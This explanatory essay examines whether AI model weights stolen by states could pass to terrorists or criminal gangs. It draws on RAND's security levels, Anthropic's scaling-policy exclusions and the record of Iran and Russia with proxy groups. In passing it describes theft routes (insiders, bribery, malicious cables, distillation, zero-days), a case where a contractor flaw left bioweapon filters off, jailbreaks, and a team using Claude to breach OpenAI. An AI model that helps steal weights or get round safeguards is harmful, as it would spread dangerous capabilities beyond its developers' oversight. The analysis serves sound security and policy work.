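# Could AI models stolen by states reach terrorists and criminals?

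## How could a model stolen by a state end up with terrorists or criminals?

Model-weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without its developer. Governments are the most capable potential thieves. Much of the worry about a thief state, meaning a government that has stolen a model's weights, concerns how that state would use the model. A separate worry is that its copy would reach a terrorist group, a criminal gang or some other non-state actor, meaning a group or individual not acting as an organ of a government.

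That second worry affects how much a developer should spend on security, because keeping out an intelligence service is far harder than keeping out a gang. A developer that only wants to keep a dangerous model away from terrorists and criminals might defend against those groups but not against states. This plan works only if the containment assumption holds, meaning that a copy stolen by a state stays with that state.

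### What a thief gets

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of an enormous set of numbers and a much shorter program for combining them. In training, the developer runs vast amounts of text through the model and gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs are good. Those numbers contain most of what the developer has paid for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of that time.

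A thief skips all of this. By RAND's account, someone who has the weights needs only two more things, computing power to run the model and the architecture, which is the design that fixes how the weights fit together. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. That price understates what a thief needs to get started, because a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of capability of its time, takes up terabytes of storage and needs a good deal of specialised hardware, owned or rented, before it can produce anything. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees have to know it, an engineer can memorise it, and a thief may be able to work it out from the weights.

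A stolen copy of a model is much worse than stolen access, because the developer can cut off access. An incident at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, shows the difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key to the company's models. These included Mythos Preview, one of its most capable, which ran on that route for roughly two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. An outsider tipped Anthropic off in April 2026, and the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It could do so because nobody had taken the weights and the contractors had only been sending requests to machines that Anthropic controlled.

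A developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights by cancelling a key. It may not even notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and if it does notice, it has no way to count further copies. Police might seize one server while a duplicate remains in another country. The developer's monitoring and filters run on its own systems, so they don't protect a stolen copy. Refusals trained into the model are still present in the copy, but whoever holds the weights can retrain it. RAND writes of models that have "irreversibly leaked", and notes that once a developer has published a model's weights, guarding any particular copy is pointless.

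A model's weights are more or less a single digital artefact, which is unusual among an AI company's secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that research know-how, by contrast, is scattered across code, documents, experimental systems and people's memories, and can't be isolated in this way. Weights are therefore easier to secure, but one successful copy takes everything, and the person who passes it on doesn't need to understand any of it.

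### Three links

Three things have to happen for a model to reach a terrorist group or a gang through a state. First, the state must steal the model's weights. Second, the copy must pass from that state to a non-state actor, on purpose or by accident, which is called onward transfer. Third, the recipient must be able to run the model and gain something from it that its other tools would not have provided. This gain is called the model's uplift.

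The middle link could come about in four ways:

- The thief state could deliberately give the model to a proxy, a non-state group that it arms, funds, directs or tolerates for its own ends.
- The copy could leak because the thief state guards it badly and outsiders break in or stumble on it.
- An official or contractor with access could copy the weights and sell them for private gain.
- The model could escape years later, after the state has passed copies to more agencies, companies and allies and one of them loses control of its own.

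A non-state group could steal the weights directly from the developer, but it would have to get past the developer's defences itself. If a state steals them first, an intelligence service does that part, and the group may need only a patron or a corrupt clerk. The weights are then only as secure as the state keeps them. RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get round an otherwise good security system, and the developer cannot inspect, move or encrypt a stolen copy.

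### How RAND ranks attackers and defences

The first step is theft, which depends on who can get past the developer's security. The usual way to assess this is the framework in RAND's 2024 report, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts, including people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies.

RAND sorted attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources and skill behind them. It then listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine families. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated or tricking an employee out of a password. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, which means training one model on a stronger model's outputs to copy some of its abilities without touching the weights. An attacker can also bribe or blackmail an employee, get an agent hired, or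 send armed men into the building. Even methods that sound expensive can be cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts then helped to score each method for each category of attacker from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score reflects the chance that a single operation using the method would succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection, so an attacker who can try many times has a better chance than the score suggests. Eight of the 38 methods were rated probably infeasible for everyone up to OC3 and feasible for the two categories above. RAND warns that many companies may overlook those eight because nobody needs to defend against them until the attacker is a state.

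The scores and further rounds of consultation led to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category. Each level is a list of measures that includes all those in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Who might mount them |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Hobbyists, and better hackers firing at random |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professional efforts (OC2) | Lone professionals, and capable groups that are not trying hard |
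| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Famous criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled staff, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions (OC4) | Many intelligence agencies and the leading state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the very best (OC5) | The most capable states, on the handful of targets they care about most |

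RAND puts terrorists, criminals and the developer's own employees together in the third row because robust defence against any of them takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL3 is therefore the natural stopping point for a developer who fears only non-state actors, but stopping there relies entirely on the assumption that states able to defeat SL3 will keep the models they steal contained.

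The jump from the third row to the fourth and fifth is large. RAND describes OC4 operations as ones that the top cyber nations can run more than 100 times a year, and cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. An OC5 operation is comparable to the work of a thousand experts over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion. States also stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. Once a state has paid for such tools, it can reuse them on other targets at little extra cost, so estimates of the cost of breaking into a company from scratch make the company look safer than it is.

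Higher security levels add new kinds of measures as well as more of them. At SL3, a company keeps its weights in central, restricted storage, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and runs a programme to catch insider threats. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. SL4 also adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. For example, if the weights took up two terabytes, sending them out through a connection limited to 10 megabits a second would take about 18 days, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and inexpensive, while others thought they would be useless against a real attacker and would cripple legitimate work.

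Such disagreement is typical of the upper half of the scale. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable. The levels are best read as informed estimates of who gets in, and the estimate for criminals is much better supported than the one for states.

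### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the US National Security Council and has examined how the two companies protect themselves, said they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this level is well below what is needed to defend against China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the paper that the companies could do much more and "should frankly be required to" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Reuters could not independently verify the report.

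Anthropic disputed how the report characterised the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The objection has some force, because outsiders cannot see much of what separates SL2 from SL3, such as how many people can access the weights, what software protects them, and whether anyone is watching for insiders. An outside reviewer could miss good controls or bad ones. But the objection mostly affects whether a company is rated slightly above or below SL3. It does little to suggest that either company can keep out a determined state, and Anthropic had conceded in its August 2026 risk report that nation-state attackers using novel chains of zero-days were outside the scope of its safeguards.

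For terrorists and criminals, though, it does matter whether the companies are fully at SL3 or somewhat below it. If they are fully at SL3, a gang that wants the weights probably cannot steal them from the developer and has to hope to get them from a state that has. If they are somewhat below it, the best criminal groups could also steal the weights directly. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) recounts how three researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Getting into a company's systems falls far short of stealing terabytes of weights, but it is not reassuring that such a small team got in.

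There is less doubt about states' hacking ability. The *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China are suspected of breaching several US government agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The hackers reportedly had an AI-powered tool called Artex that automates attacks. AI companies have noticed the danger, and OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA as foreign spies target the industry, according to Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026).

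### Has it happened?

There is no publicly known case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights and a terrorist or criminal group later obtaining and using them. The International AI Safety Report 2026 identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case has come to light in the year since. RAND counts at least one leading model of its time, and arguably two, that leaked permanently. These came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and no state was behind the leaks.

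The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. Most state-grade intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that had copied a model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the victim might too. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that no stolen model has reached criminals or terrorists. If criminals were trading or using one, many people would handle it, some of them careless or under police surveillance, and it would be much harder to hide than a file on an intelligence service's own servers. A single group using its copy sparingly could still escape notice, particularly if its output looked like that of the models anyone can download.

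## Why do AI companies plan for criminal thieves but leave out states?

Anthropic chooses its security measures by asking what harm a model could help someone cause, who would need that help, and how good those people are at breaking into computers. A company that reasons this way can spend heavily on keeping out criminal gangs and still promise nothing about intelligence services. Anthropic has published its reasons for leaving states out, so outsiders can check them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI have their own security provisions, and a weakness in Anthropic's argument doesn't necessarily apply to them.

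### The October 2024 exclusion

Anthropic's rules come from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that it first issued in September 2023 and has revised many times since. Until 2026, the policy set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model becomes markedly more dangerous, and required Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place once a model reached one. These consisted of deployment safeguards, such as filters that stop customers misusing the model, and security safeguards against theft. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3 differs from RAND's SL3, though both are aimed at much the same attackers.

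The ASL-3 safeguards were for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic worried that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to do this kind of damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate.

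The list of thieves that ASL-3 had to stop appears in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an unofficial copy of the October 2024 text, and Anthropic kept the same wording in version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). In scope were hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that attack widely without singling out a victim. Two groups were out of scope:

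- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with new methods of attack or by compromising an insider
- about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can develop new attacks using zero-days

Anthropic's reason for leaving them out was that further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm".

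Many of the measures that hinder a criminal gang also hinder a spy, but Anthropic did not have to show that they would stop attackers who were out of scope. The original 2023 policy was a little more ambitious, since ASL-3 was then meant to provide some defence against state-level attackers in general. Anthropic's changelog describes the 2024 change as a clarification of who was in and out of scope.

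The "further testing" in the exclusion was a second round of assessment, in which Anthropic had to confirm that a model needing ASL-3 protections was still well short of the next thresholds up. Anthropic added one of these thresholds in March 2025, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and expected such models to need ASL-4 protections (Anthropic, 2026). The exclusion would therefore lapse once a model became that useful to a state's own weapons scientists.

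This reasoning fits the ten or so non-state groups less well than it fits the states. These groups are on the list because they are skilled at hacking, which is little evidence of skill at biology. A government that can steal a frontier model very probably employs microbiologists, or could, but a criminal group that buys zero-days may not know any. Anthropic may have assumed that a state-backed group can also call on the state's scientists. That could be right for some proxies, but a state that supplies money and hacking tools doesn't necessarily supply a weapons laboratory. The claim that these groups would gain little from the model therefore looks doubtful, even if they steal it themselves and never pass it on.

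### Claude Opus 4 and the insiders

Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, as a precaution, when it released Claude Opus 4. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not established that the model crossed the weapons threshold, but could no longer rule it out because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests.

Anthropic added more than 100 new security controls. It began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Employees who wanted access to the weights now needed a physical security key, a written justification and a second person's approval, and their access expired after a set time. About 5.2% of staff worked on security or closely related work, near the low end of the 5–10% the company had said the standard would require.

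The same document explains why Anthropic cared about theft. Experts had told the company that making such a weapon takes a long time, often fails and requires repeated help, so a customer using Anthropic's service to make one would have to get past its filters many times. Anyone running stolen weights would not face those filters, whether they were the thief or had received a copy later.

In the same month, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves its standard has to stop. The 2024 text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them. A "sophisticated" insider is one who has, or can request, even temporary access to the systems that process the weights. The standard still covers "basic" insiders, who have no such access. It therefore does not have to stop the employees best placed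 to copy the weights, although the two-person rule is clearly meant to make it harder for them.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog, which is reprinted in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It was considering a catastrophe in which large numbers of people have access to an unguarded model. It judged that a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft. It also judged that the few employees who might be capable of stealing the model didn't change the level of risk much.

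This makes sense if only the thief uses the stolen model. A jailbreak posted on a public forum could reach thousands of people, while a spy who copies the weights is one user. But the weights could also be posted on a forum, which would be worse because Anthropic aims to counter a jailbreak within days or weeks. Anthropic counted thieves instead of eventual users, so it assumed that the number of users would stay small.

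### Version 3 and the recommendations for everyone else

Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The old policy had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argued that if one developer paused development to build better protections while others carried on without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world might be less safe.

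The new policy therefore has two sets of safeguards. One is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of anyone else. The other is what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to on its own. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, sets them side by side for each dangerous capability. The parts that bear on theft are these:

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all frontier developers |
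|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, including through stolen weights. Precautions against "opportunistic theft" |
| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use | The same argument for well-resourced groups. Security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
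| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams | Ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, and full logging of AI development | The same argument even for users backed by leading states. Security roughly in line with SL4 |

The second and third rows cover states, but mostly in recommendations for the industry. For new biological weapons, Anthropic thinks the industry probably needs SL4, but promises ASL-3 strength for itself. In the third row, it plans to work on stopping the strongest attackers, and by April it had launched the research projects, but these are still some way from a working defence. The recommendation would also only require developers to defend against the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime, so members of such a regime wouldn't need to guard against theft by each other.

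The first row matters most for terrorists and criminals. A developer is supposed to argue that the theft of weights won't make small teams much more dangerous. The wording doesn't require the small team to be the thief, so a gang running a copy that a state had stolen would count. Yet the precautions in the same row, such as central control of outside applications and software updates, are meant to stop opportunistic theft, not a foreign intelligence service that spends a year on a target. Those precautions could satisfy the test only if the more determined thieves kept their copies to themselves.

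### What Anthropic said in August 2026

Anthropic's latest full account of its defences is its August 2026 risk report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of it, summarises the appendix on weight security. The ASL-3 protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new zero-day chains. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers too.

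The appendix lists ten controls, with caveats on six of them blacked out, and gives three reasons to expect that protecting the weights will get harder. First, Anthropic is adding computing capacity from suppliers whose own security varies. Second, AI improves attacks faster than it improves defences. Third, the more Anthropic does to stop people abusing its service, by checking customers and making distillation harder, the more attractive stealing the weights becomes.

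Anthropic changed its stated reason for leaving states out of its plans between 2024 and August 2026. In 2024, it said that states would gain little from stealing its models. By August 2026, it said that nobody could keep them out. These claims are very different, because a company could believe the second and still think that a theft by a state would be a disaster.

The first claim has become harder to defend. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, one of its most capable models in 2026, fell short of the threshold for creating new weapons. But it called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Fable 5, the version Anthropic released to the public, has the same weights as Mythos 5 and a broader set of filters, but a thief would take the weights without the filters.

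In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) writes that Anthropic presumes a well-resourced group would gain little help with known weapons, which it could make anyway, but may gain a good deal of help with new ones. The blogger mostly rejects this distinction because "making it a lot easier still matters" even for a group that could already succeed. That objection seems right, though limited. A state that would need five years to build a known weapon might not try, but it might reconsider if the work took only one year.

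Another gap is that Anthropic has no threshold for offensive hacking that would trigger stronger protection of its model weights, although hacking was probably the area of fastest change in its August report. Since 2024 it has instead treated hacking as a subject for continuing assessment. OpenAI appears to treat it more formally. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. But that decision was about release, and it doesn't show which thieves OpenAI was preparing for.

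### The missing premise

The argument for planning against criminals and leaving out states can be written as three steps:

1. The harm to prevent is a catastrophe caused by individuals or small groups who could not have managed it without the model.
2. A state able to steal the model in a targeted operation would gain little of that kind of ability from it.
3. Therefore theft by a state adds little to that harm.

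The conclusion follows only if we add the containment assumption, because the first premise is about what small groups might do with a model and the second is about what a state might do with it.

A small piece of algebra makes the gap easier to see. Let *p* be the chance that a state steals the weights, *S* the harm that the state then does with them, *q* the chance that its copy reaches a non-state group, and *G* the harm that the group does. Leaving aside any knock-on effects, the expected harm from theft by a state is roughly:

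*p* × (*S* + *q* × *G*)

The second premise is a reason to think that *S* is small, but it has no bearing on *q* or *G*, and the first premise is in effect the claim that *G* is large. The exclusion is therefore safe only if *q* or *p* is tiny. There is no reason to expect *p* to be small just because the model is of little use for weapons. A government might steal a frontier model to write software, help its own AI companies or break into foreign networks, and the copy would still contain whatever the model knows about pathogens.

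Anthropic does not state or defend the containment assumption in the 2024 scope clause, in its explanation for excluding insiders, or in version 3.4 of the policy. The 2024 clause is about the excluded groups' own ability to do harm. The published text doesn't show whether Anthropic considered onward transfer and thought it negligible, or didn't consider it.

Elsewhere the company has argued the opposite. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns about foreign laboratories that train their own models on Claude's outputs. If those laboratories publish the resulting models, it says, dangerous capabilities "spread freely beyond any single government's control". Distillation isn't weight theft, and commercial laboratories have more reason than intelligence services to publish a model. Still, Anthropic accepts that what an organisation in a rival state takes can become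 available to everyone, and a stolen model would be more capable than one trained on its outputs.

In Anthropic's estimates for new biological weapons, the risk also depends heavily on how many people hold a model. As thezvi reports them, the company put the chance that any one threat actor makes a serious attempt at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, on purpose or by accident, at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates run from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which corresponds to about ten actors. If a leak doubled the number of groups with the money, the staff and the model, the risk would double by the same arithmetic. Thezvi accepts that such an event is unlikely only while the capable groups remain few and do not include the major terrorist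 organisations and states.

### The case for leaving states out

A company can still have good reasons to exclude states. One is that a standard has to be achievable to change what anyone does. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had promised not to train more capable models until it had met the ASL-3 Security Standard for the models that required it, and to delete a model's weights in the unlikely event that no interim measure was adequate. If that standard had included targeted attacks by states, Anthropic would probably have had to stop work or quietly ignore its own rule. Neither would have kept frontier models from foreign states if competitors with no better security had carried on. A standard that a company can meet and outsiders can check at least protects models from the much larger number of attackers who are not states.

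The claim about states is also stronger than it may sound if it is limited to known weapons. A government with an established chemical or biological weapons programme already has trained staff, laboratories, materials and records of what worked, so a model that can bring a science graduate up to the level of a competent technician offers it very little. The risk that such a state would steal a model for help with known weapons would therefore be a weak reason for a developer to spend enormous sums on security.

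Leaving out states may also be a matter of priorities. If most would-be poisoners will try the public service first, spending more on filters may prevent more harm than spending more on defences against spies. Anthropic judges a jailbreak to be the likelier route to mass access, which is plausible, particularly because a jailbreak costs far less than a state intelligence operation and many more people can look for one. On this view, a small chance that a state would pass on a stolen model is not enough reason to include states. But Anthropic has not published an estimate of that chance, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its priorities are right.

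The last reason is that Anthropic never meant the exclusion to be permanent. Under the 2025 policy, a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme was expected to trigger ASL-4, which would require protection against theft by states. This safeguard depends on how much the model would help the state that stole it. But a model becomes dangerous in the hands of a small group at a lower threshold, when it can help people with a basic scientific education. A model between the two thresholds is very useful to an amateur, even though it offers little to a state's weapons scientists. The policy did not require Anthropic to protect such a model from states, although this is when it matters most whether a state keeps its stolen copy to itself.

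## Would a state give a stolen model to an allied armed group or criminal gang?

A state that stole a model could send a copy to an allied armed group or gang. Nobody has publicly reported a government doing this, so we have to infer from how governments handle other dangerous things they own, and that evidence is mixed. Iran has supplied armed groups with missiles for many years but, as far as outsiders know, never gave them any of the chemical weapons it held for more than 15 years. Whether a state would share a stolen model depends largely on whether the model is more like a missile or a chemical weapon.

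### The argument from nuclear weapons

The best-developed argument that a state would not share a stolen model comes from work on nuclear terrorism. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, 2013) argues against a long-standing fear among American officials that a hostile government would secretly give terrorists a bomb and stay anonymous after they set it off. That fear helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

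They argue that a leader who didn't care about retaliation could use the bomb directly, and would have no reason to trust terrorists with it. Giving it to terrorists makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation and expects to avoid it by staying anonymous. So their argument depends on attribution, meaning how often investigators work out who was behind an attack.

Nobody has carried out a nuclear terrorist attack, so Lieber and Press counted conventional ones. Their summary, *The Sham of All Fears* (2013), reports that investigators identified the group responsible for roughly three-quarters of the attacks that killed 100 people or more. For attacks that killed at least ten people on the territory of the United States or a major ally, they identified the group in 36 of 37 cases (97%). The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,”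 But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) gives the rate for attacks with four deaths or fewer as only 40%.

These percentages only cover tracing an attack to the group responsible. To trace the group to its government, Lieber and Press relied on a list of known sponsors and an argument about trust. A government would choose a group it had worked with for years, because the group's members would have to keep the secret indefinitely. Few established groups have state sponsors, and those that do typically have one, so identifying the group nearly identifies the government. In their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, Lieber and Press find it implausible that Pakistan would entrust its future to Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that Iran sponsors. By their count, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material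 to make one. They concluded that handing over a bomb would be as suicidal as using it.

The 97% figure is less certain than it looks. It is based on only 37 attacks, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as about 86%. Worldwide, more than a quarter of the attacks that killed over 100 people remained unsolved. A reader of the summary also asked how many attributions came from groups admitting responsibility. This matters because a group working secretly for a government would have good reason not to admit it. Press had already pointed out that the United States firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before al-Qaeda claimed them, but that is only one case, and it received the biggest investigation of its time.

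Others had doubted that attribution could support this much deterrence. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, called the prospects uncertain even with the best tracing the United States could develop. Lieber and Press replied to such doubts that the debate focused too much on laboratory work on nuclear material. They argued that investigators usually solve attacks through phone intercepts, informants, routine detective work and tips from allies, none of which requires a sample of the bomb.

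Another criticism is that the article refuted the least likely scenario. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation found it hard to imagine any sane government giving a bomb to a group it didn't control, and thought terrorists were much more likely to steal nuclear material and build their own. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) also treats a home-made device as a more likely threat than a finished weapon. Christine Leah, reviewing the article in *Article Review 25* (2013), noted that it assumes a state source and leaves out individuals such as the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan, who ran a network selling nuclear technology. She also asked what deters states from giving terrorists other kinds of military equipment. This is the most useful criticism for a stolen model, because governments often give away such equipment.

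### What sponsors give and what they keep

Iran helped to create Hezbollah in the early 1980s out of several small Shia organisations. *Iran, Terrorism, and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, by the political scientist Daniel Byman (2008), reports that Iran also trained the group, shared intelligence with it and paid it perhaps $100 million a year. Some Iranian arms reached Hezbollah through Damascus airport under Bashar al-Assad, whose government added missiles of its own, according to an account published by the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Some estimates put the number of missiles delivered as high as 10,000.

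Iran's support for the Houthis, the movement that controls Yemen's capital, has also been visible. The US Defense Intelligence Agency compared published photographs of Iranian missiles and drones with those the Houthis displayed and fired. According to a summary of the results by CENTCOM, the American military command for the region, Iran's Revolutionary Guards have given the Houthis training and a growing arsenal of sophisticated weapons since 2014. The Houthis also took large quantities of weapons from the Yemeni army, according to *How Seized Stockpiles, Iran and Chinese Parts Built the Houthis’ Missile and Drone Arsenal* (Abdelrahman, 2026).

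Public exposure has not stopped Iran from supporting the Houthis. At an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council on 13 July 2026, members condemned Iran's alleged support for the group, according to Arab News' *Security Council members rally behind Saudi Arabia* (2026). The same day, Iran flew between 10 and 21 Revolutionary Guards personnel to Yemen, with missile and drone equipment and gold to fund the Houthis, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Iran flew IRGC commanders, missile gear to Yemen's Houthis* (2026). The report relies on four sources, two of them Iranian.

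Iran sent more missiles even after investigators had traced earlier ones to it and diplomats had said so publicly. This makes it very hard to extend Lieber and Press's argument to other weapons. Attribution deters a state only if the punishment that follows outweighs the benefit of arming the group. It obviously does for a nuclear bomb, but Iran has judged for years that it doesn't for missiles.

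Iran did not give its allied groups chemical weapons, and Byman's explanation doesn't rest only on the risk of an attack being traced back to Iran. These groups could already kill plenty of people with truck bombs and rockets, so chemical weapons would have added little. Chemical weapons would also have been hard to use well, and they would have disgusted many of the people whose support Hezbollah wanted. Iran's favoured groups, unlike al-Qaeda, weren't asking for them. Iran also expected massive retaliation for a chemical attack, even if it had worked through intermediaries.

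Sponsors also restrain the groups they arm. After the 1996 bombing of the Khobar Towers in Saudi Arabia, which killed American troops, Iran stopped backing attacks by Gulf Shia groups on US forces because it feared escalation. According to Brookings (2012), Byman has argued that cutting a group off from its sponsor can therefore make the group more violent. But this restraint depends on a close relationship. Some governments tolerate a group without directing it, and Iran had only weak control over the al-Qaeda leaders it sheltered. Byman cites reports that they played a major role in attacks in Saudi Arabia in May 2003 while Iran was supposedly watching them.

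Byman makes one exception to his forecast that Iran would keep holding back. If it faced a truly grave threat, such as an invasion, many of its usual cautions "would go out the window". The JC reported that Matthew Levitt, an American expert on Hezbollah and Hamas, warned in 2024 that Iran had developed weapons based on opioids such as fentanyl and could supply them to its allies, though he did not document a transfer. Iran has since been in open conflict with the United States and Israel, which makes Byman's exception less hypothetical, but the cargo Reuters described in July 2026 still consisted of the usual advisers, missile parts, drone equipment and gold.

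Governments usually deal with criminal gangs differently. Evil Corp was a family-run hacking group in Moscow that extorted at least $300 million from victims worldwide. Before 2019, Russian intelligence services tasked the group with cyber attacks and espionage against NATO allies, according to *Evil Corp* (2024), a history by Britain's National Crime Agency. The group's leader, Maksim Yakubets, handled its relationship with them with help from his father-in-law, a former senior officer of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. When the United States sanctioned and indicted members in December 2019, the father-in-law used his influence to keep the Russian authorities from pursuing them.

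In that account, Evil Corp used its hacking skills for the Russian state and got protection in return. The agency does not report that the state gave the group hacking tools, and the group had little need for them because it wrote its own. This suggests that a government may value a gang for skills it already has.

Evil Corp's later history gives a sponsor another reason not to hand over anything valuable. The group rented out Dridex, its network of infected computers, to other criminals. It split bitterly in 2019, and one faction developed a rival strain of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. Yakubets's deputy, Aleksandr Ryzhenkov, later took part in attacks with LockBit, another ransomware operation. The National Crime Agency's *Further members of Evil Corp cyber crime group exposed* (2024) also reports that sanctions drove many members underground. If Russian intelligence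 had given Evil Corp a frontier model's weights in 2018, several competing groups might have had copies within a few years.

### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

A state that gives away a copy of a model still has the model, unlike a state that gives away a missile or a nuclear weapon. This removes an obvious reason to withhold it, but also one of the sponsor's main ways of keeping control. Hezbollah uses up its missiles and needs more, so Iran can cut off supplies if it disapproves of how the group is using them. A group with a model's weights can run them as often as it likes and give copies to others, including the sponsor's enemies. Leah wondered why any state would give a terrorist group "undue power and influence" by arming it with something so powerful when conventional weapons are easier to regulate. The objection applies to weights too, although it weakens with time, because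 models go out of date quickly and a group that wanted the next one would have to stay on good terms with its supplier.

A model file would also leave much less physical evidence than a missile. American analysts could match photographs of Houthi missiles to Iranian ones, but a photograph of a storage drive would not show what model was on it. The equipment needed to run a frontier model is more conspicuous. If an armed group received a rack of specialised chips from abroad, customs officers could intercept it, informants could mention it and an enemy could bomb it. The group could rent computing power instead, but the provider would have records.

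Lieber and Press's argument also relied on there being very few suspects, and a stolen model would have many more. Many intelligence agencies could probably get past the defences of the leading American companies. The suspects might also include a disgruntled employee or a criminal group that stole the weights directly. In the nuclear case, investigators who identify the group have nearly identified the government that supplied it. But if they found a copy of a stolen model on a militia's server, they could reasonably guess that the militia's patron had supplied it but couldn't rule out other sources.

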